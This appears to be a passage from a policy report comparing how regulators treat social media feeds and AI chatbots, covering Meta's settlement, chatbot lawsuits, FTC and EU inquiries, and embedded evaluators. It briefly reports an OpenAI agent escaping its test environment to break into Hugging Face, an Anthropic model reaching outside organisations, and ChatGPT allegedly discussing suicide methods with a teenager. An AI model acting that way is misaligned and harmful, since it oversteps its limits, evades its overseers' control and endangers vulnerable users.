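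Later in August, Meta settled with nearly all the other states during a trial in Oakland. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put the maximum at $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta owes most of the rest only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The multistate settlement will cost it about three months' profit, according to Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*.

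Ranking was only a small part of the deal. Teenagers will be able to switch from personalised ranking to a chronological feed, but Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that few will, because people seldom change default settings. She added that the option covers only the home feed, and that she would have preferred a feed users could tune by choosing subjects and people rather than a chronological one.

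Most of the other terms limit when and how long teenagers use the apps. ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) describes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18. A time limit restricts every feed equally, whether its ranking is strong or weak. The deal also does not restrict infinite scroll.

### Age limits

Australia chose to keep children off social media rather than change what they see there. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X have had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from having an account, and a court can fine them up to A$49.5 million if they don't. By January 2026 the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the government.

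The Australian law is a strong measure against impersonal systems with huge reach, but it regulates who can have an account rather than how platforms optimise what they show. It applies to services that let people interact socially and post material, so a platform could drop its ranking algorithm and still be covered. Children can still watch YouTube without an account, and the site can recommend videos to them based on what they have just watched.

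### Lawsuits over chatbots

The best-known case against a companion chatbot followed the death of the 14-year-old Character.AI user described above. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot compare the settlement amounts with Meta's.

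In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's isolation and discussed suicide methods with him. OpenAI denies that it is to blame. The parents object to the chatbot's human-like expressions of empathy, its memory of earlier conversations and its habit of agreeing with the user, and they claim that OpenAI chose these features to increase engagement. They are therefore challenging human-likeness as a way of holding attention, much as the plaintiffs in the cases against Instagram are challenging autoplay.

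The resemblance is partly due to the lawyers. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which sues Meta and TikTok on behalf of young people, also represented Garcia, and in November 2025 it helped bring seven more suits against OpenAI. The firm began with cases about feeds and then applied the same kind of argument to chatbots. This suggests that lawyers look for an identifiable victim and a product designed to keep people using it, rather than for human-likeness.

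### What the FTC and the AI Office asked for

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has run two inquiries into chatbot companies. In the first, in September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

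The second began in the summer of 2026 and concerns possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas demanded documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

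The European Union's first steps to enforce its rules on general-purpose models also concerned safety and security. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The requests, first reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026), and providers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

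In October the Commission said OpenAI and Anthropic had received such requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, links them to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office decided the documents the companies volunteered were not enough.

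The Commission has stronger powers than requesting information. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In extreme cases it can recall a model, a spokesman said in September (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But it is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, possibly before the company has put it on the market, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

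None of this looks like a response to human-like presentation, which played no part in the break-ins. The FTC's earlier inquiry into AI companions fits the human-likeness theory better. The two inquiries involve some of the same companies, so counting both as "action against chatbots" hides the difference.

The AI Office was also not much quicker to act than the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act. It sent its first requests 22 days after gaining its powers. The first large platforms had to comply with the Digital Services Act from 25 August 2023, and the Commission sent X a formal request 48 days later, after false and violent posts spread on the platform following the Hamas attack on Israel. That emergency prompted the request, and the summer's hacking incidents may similarly have prompted some of the questions to AI companies.

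### Rents, trading and Replika

Large feeds and the leading chatbots both have enormous reach, but only the chatbots are human-like. To separate the effects of human-likeness and influence, we also need to examine influential systems that nobody talks to and human-like systems with few users.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that it used confidential data from rival landlords and so let them raise rents together instead of competing. Tenants did not talk to the software and often did not know it existed. White House economists estimated in December 2024 that such software cost tenants in buildings that used it an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023.

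In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars its software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and allows the software to be trained on such data only when the data is at least a year old. RealPage must also accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms limit the data used for optimisation, but the software can still look for the most profitable rent. New York has gone further and banned landlords from using algorithms to coordinate rents.

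Officials could sue RealPage under existing law, because price-fixing has been illegal in the United States since 1890. They could also judge harm against a clear standard, the rent a tenant would pay in a competitive market. Nobody has defined a comparable standard for anger or screen time, so it is much harder for a regulator to show that a feed has caused too much of either.

Automated trading is even less human-like, and regulators supervise it closely. After US share prices briefly collapsed in the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required brokers to have controls that block faulty orders before they reach the market. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on faulty software, which sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, and in 2013 the SEC fined it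 $12 million for inadequate controls.

Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms to test a trading algorithm before they use it. The firm has to:

1. test the algorithm in an environment separate from the live market
2. check that it works properly with the exchange's own systems
3. set limits on its first live use, such as the number and value of orders
4. keep a "kill" function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

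Regulators therefore do require tests of impersonal optimisers before launch when they fear sudden and obvious losses. The financial loss from Knight's mistake was clear within an hour, but a bad change to a feed may cause no such loss, even if it affects many more people.

The companion app Replika is very human-like but has much less reach than a large social media feed. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million for using people's data without a valid legal basis and failing to check their ages.

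Replika's fine is much smaller than X's €120 million fine, but Replika also has far fewer users. X had roughly 100 million monthly users in the EU, so its fine came to about €1.20 per user. Replika's fine would be that low per user only if the app had more than 4 million users in Italy, or about 7% of the population. Relative to its number of users, Replika probably got more scrutiny than X. This supports the human-likeness theory, though different authorities imposed the two fines under different laws.

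The Italian authority's earlier action against TikTok suggests another explanation, which is concern for children. In January 2021, two years before it acted against Replika, the authority ordered TikTok to stop processing the data of Italian users whose age the company could not confirm. A ten-year-old girl in Palermo had just died, reportedly after taking part in a challenge on the app. The authority therefore used similar powers against a feed and a companion, both times out of worry about children. The theory about identifiable victims fits the TikTok order, which followed a death, better than the Replika order, which followed reports of sexual messages to minors but no death.

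### Who can inspect a model

Penalties show how much a regulator is willing to demand, but not how well outsiders understand a system. Outsiders understand language models better. Government institutes and independent groups often test these models before release, and some evaluators now work inside the companies that develop them.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

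The largest social media platforms must also admit outside auditors every year under the Digital Services Act. Meta's settlement adds an auditor that the company and the states must agree on. The main differences are in what the inspectors may see and publish.

| Inspectors | Basis | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Voluntary | Much of what an employee can see | Their own reports, which Anthropic can't veto but can redact narrowly |
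| Four groups at OpenAI | Voluntary | What each agreement covers | Their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential details and ask for a delay |
| Auditors of large platforms in the EU | Required by law | The data and premises they need for the audit | The company publishes the audit report and can remove confidential parts |
| Auditor of Meta's settlement | Required by the settlement | Staff, systems, raw data and internal documents | Reports to the states, probably confidential |

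Meta's settlement, under its terms, gives the auditor access comparable to METR's. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit whose members have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the public is unlikely to see the data. The auditor will check whether Meta has made the changes it promised, which is a narrower task than finding out how the ranking affects teenagers. Meta has to write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are not binding.

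The voluntary arrangements are weak in a different way, because they depend on the company's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could presumably end the agreements, whereas a platform can't legally refuse its yearly audit. A company that fears what evaluators will find doesn't have to invite any. The EU could make up for this by testing models itself, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit has only 36 staff.

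Inspectors in the two industries also look for different things. METR is known for measuring what models can do on their own, and Apollo Research for testing whether they deceive people. Such work is unlikely to show whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. A platform's auditors must consider risks to mental health, but they mainly judge whether the company met its obligations. In both industries, outsiders could study a company closely without learning how its product affects an ordinary user over a year.

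Audits also reveal problems later than tests before release can. Suppose an audit covers 12 months and the company publishes it three months later. The public would wait 15 months to read in the audit about a harmful ranking change made on the first day of that period, and three months for one made on the last day. If changes are spread evenly over the year, the average wait is nine months, by which time the company may have replaced the ranking model. Tests before release can find a problem before the public uses the model, but only if the problem appears in a test.

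None of the platform rules or agreements described here requires an outsider to test a ranking model before launch. The closest requirement is in the Digital Services Act, which requires the company to assess the risks itself before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok under this rule for launching a rewards scheme in France and Spain without assessing the risks first. The scheme was part of TikTok Lite, a version of the app, and gave people points for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and promised in August to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

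Officials can also demand information about changes to a feed. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it, and to keep records of any further changes until the end of the year. A duty to keep records does not require X to test a new model before releasing it to the public.

General capability and practical convenience explain the depth of inspection better than human-likeness does. The companies that have announced on-site evaluators build some of the most capable models in the world. If human-likeness were the explanation, we would expect makers of companion chatbots to have them instead. The evaluators concentrate on dangerous abilities, many of which would remain if a model could only write code. Convenience matters because people can question a language model before its release, whereas engineers normally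 judge a new ranking system by showing its choices to real users.

### How long lawmakers took

Lawmakers may be harder on chatbots because they regret how long they took to regulate social media. At a Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. If so, the delay between mass use and regulation should be shorter for chatbots than for social media feeds.

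We measure the delay for feeds from October 2009, when Facebook made a ranked feed the default for its more than 300 million users, and for chatbots from January 2023, when ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users. In the EU, the main duties on feeds began in August 2023 and those on general-purpose models in August 2025. For California, the table uses the dates the governor signed the laws on addictive feeds and companion chatbots, because a court challenge delayed part of the feeds law.

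| Place | Feeds | Delay | Chatbots | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | October 2009 to August 2023 | 13 years 10 months | January 2023 to August 2025 | 2 years 7 months |
| California | October 2009 to September 2024 | 14 years 11 months | January 2023 to October 2025 | 2 years 9 months |

In both places, regulators took more than five times as long to act on feeds as on chatbots. The gap was even wider in China. The news app Toutiao, which built its business on personalised recommendations, launched in August 2012, and the rules on recommendation algorithms took effect nine and a half years later. The rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, about two weeks before Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public.

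These delays depend heavily on which start and end dates we choose. Few people in 2009 thought a ranked feed was dangerous. If we count from March 2018, when the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data made social media a major political issue, the EU's delay for feeds falls to five years and five months, about twice the delay for chatbots. The EU also required many online platforms to explain their rankings to business users from July 2020, three years before the Digital Services Act applied to the largest platforms. General data protection law covered both technologies from the start. Italy's regulator used it to block ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, about two months after the chatbot reached 100 million users.

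The EU did not regulate AI faster than online platforms either. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the first large platforms had to comply 32 months later. It proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for general-purpose models began after more than 51 months. Chatbots still went unregulated for less time than platforms had, because the Commission had proposed a law on AI 19 months before ChatGPT existed and lawmakers could add the new models to it. This fits the idea that politicians had learned to start early, but it also involved luck, since ChatGPT arrived while the bill could still be amended.

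Voice assistants suggest that human-likeness alone does not explain the short delay. Apple launched Siri in October 2011 with a name, a voice and a stock of jokes, and by the start of 2016 hundreds of millions of people had it on their phones. The EU's duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI began in August 2026, more than ten years later. If a human-like manner were enough to alarm lawmakers, they would have acted much sooner. But Siri could do little, and it became popular before politicians began to regret their slowness on social media. The long delay therefore fits both the theory that lawmakers respond to capability and the theory that they now act faster because of that regret.

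Image generators provide the opposite test, because they are recent and powerful but don't hold conversations. In May 2025, the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. This was 33 months after the release of the widely used generator Stable Diffusion, the same delay as for California's law on companion chatbots. The EU banned AI systems that produce such images, with effect from 2 December 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Lawmakers seem to have acted sooner on new AI products in general, whether or not those products talked like people.
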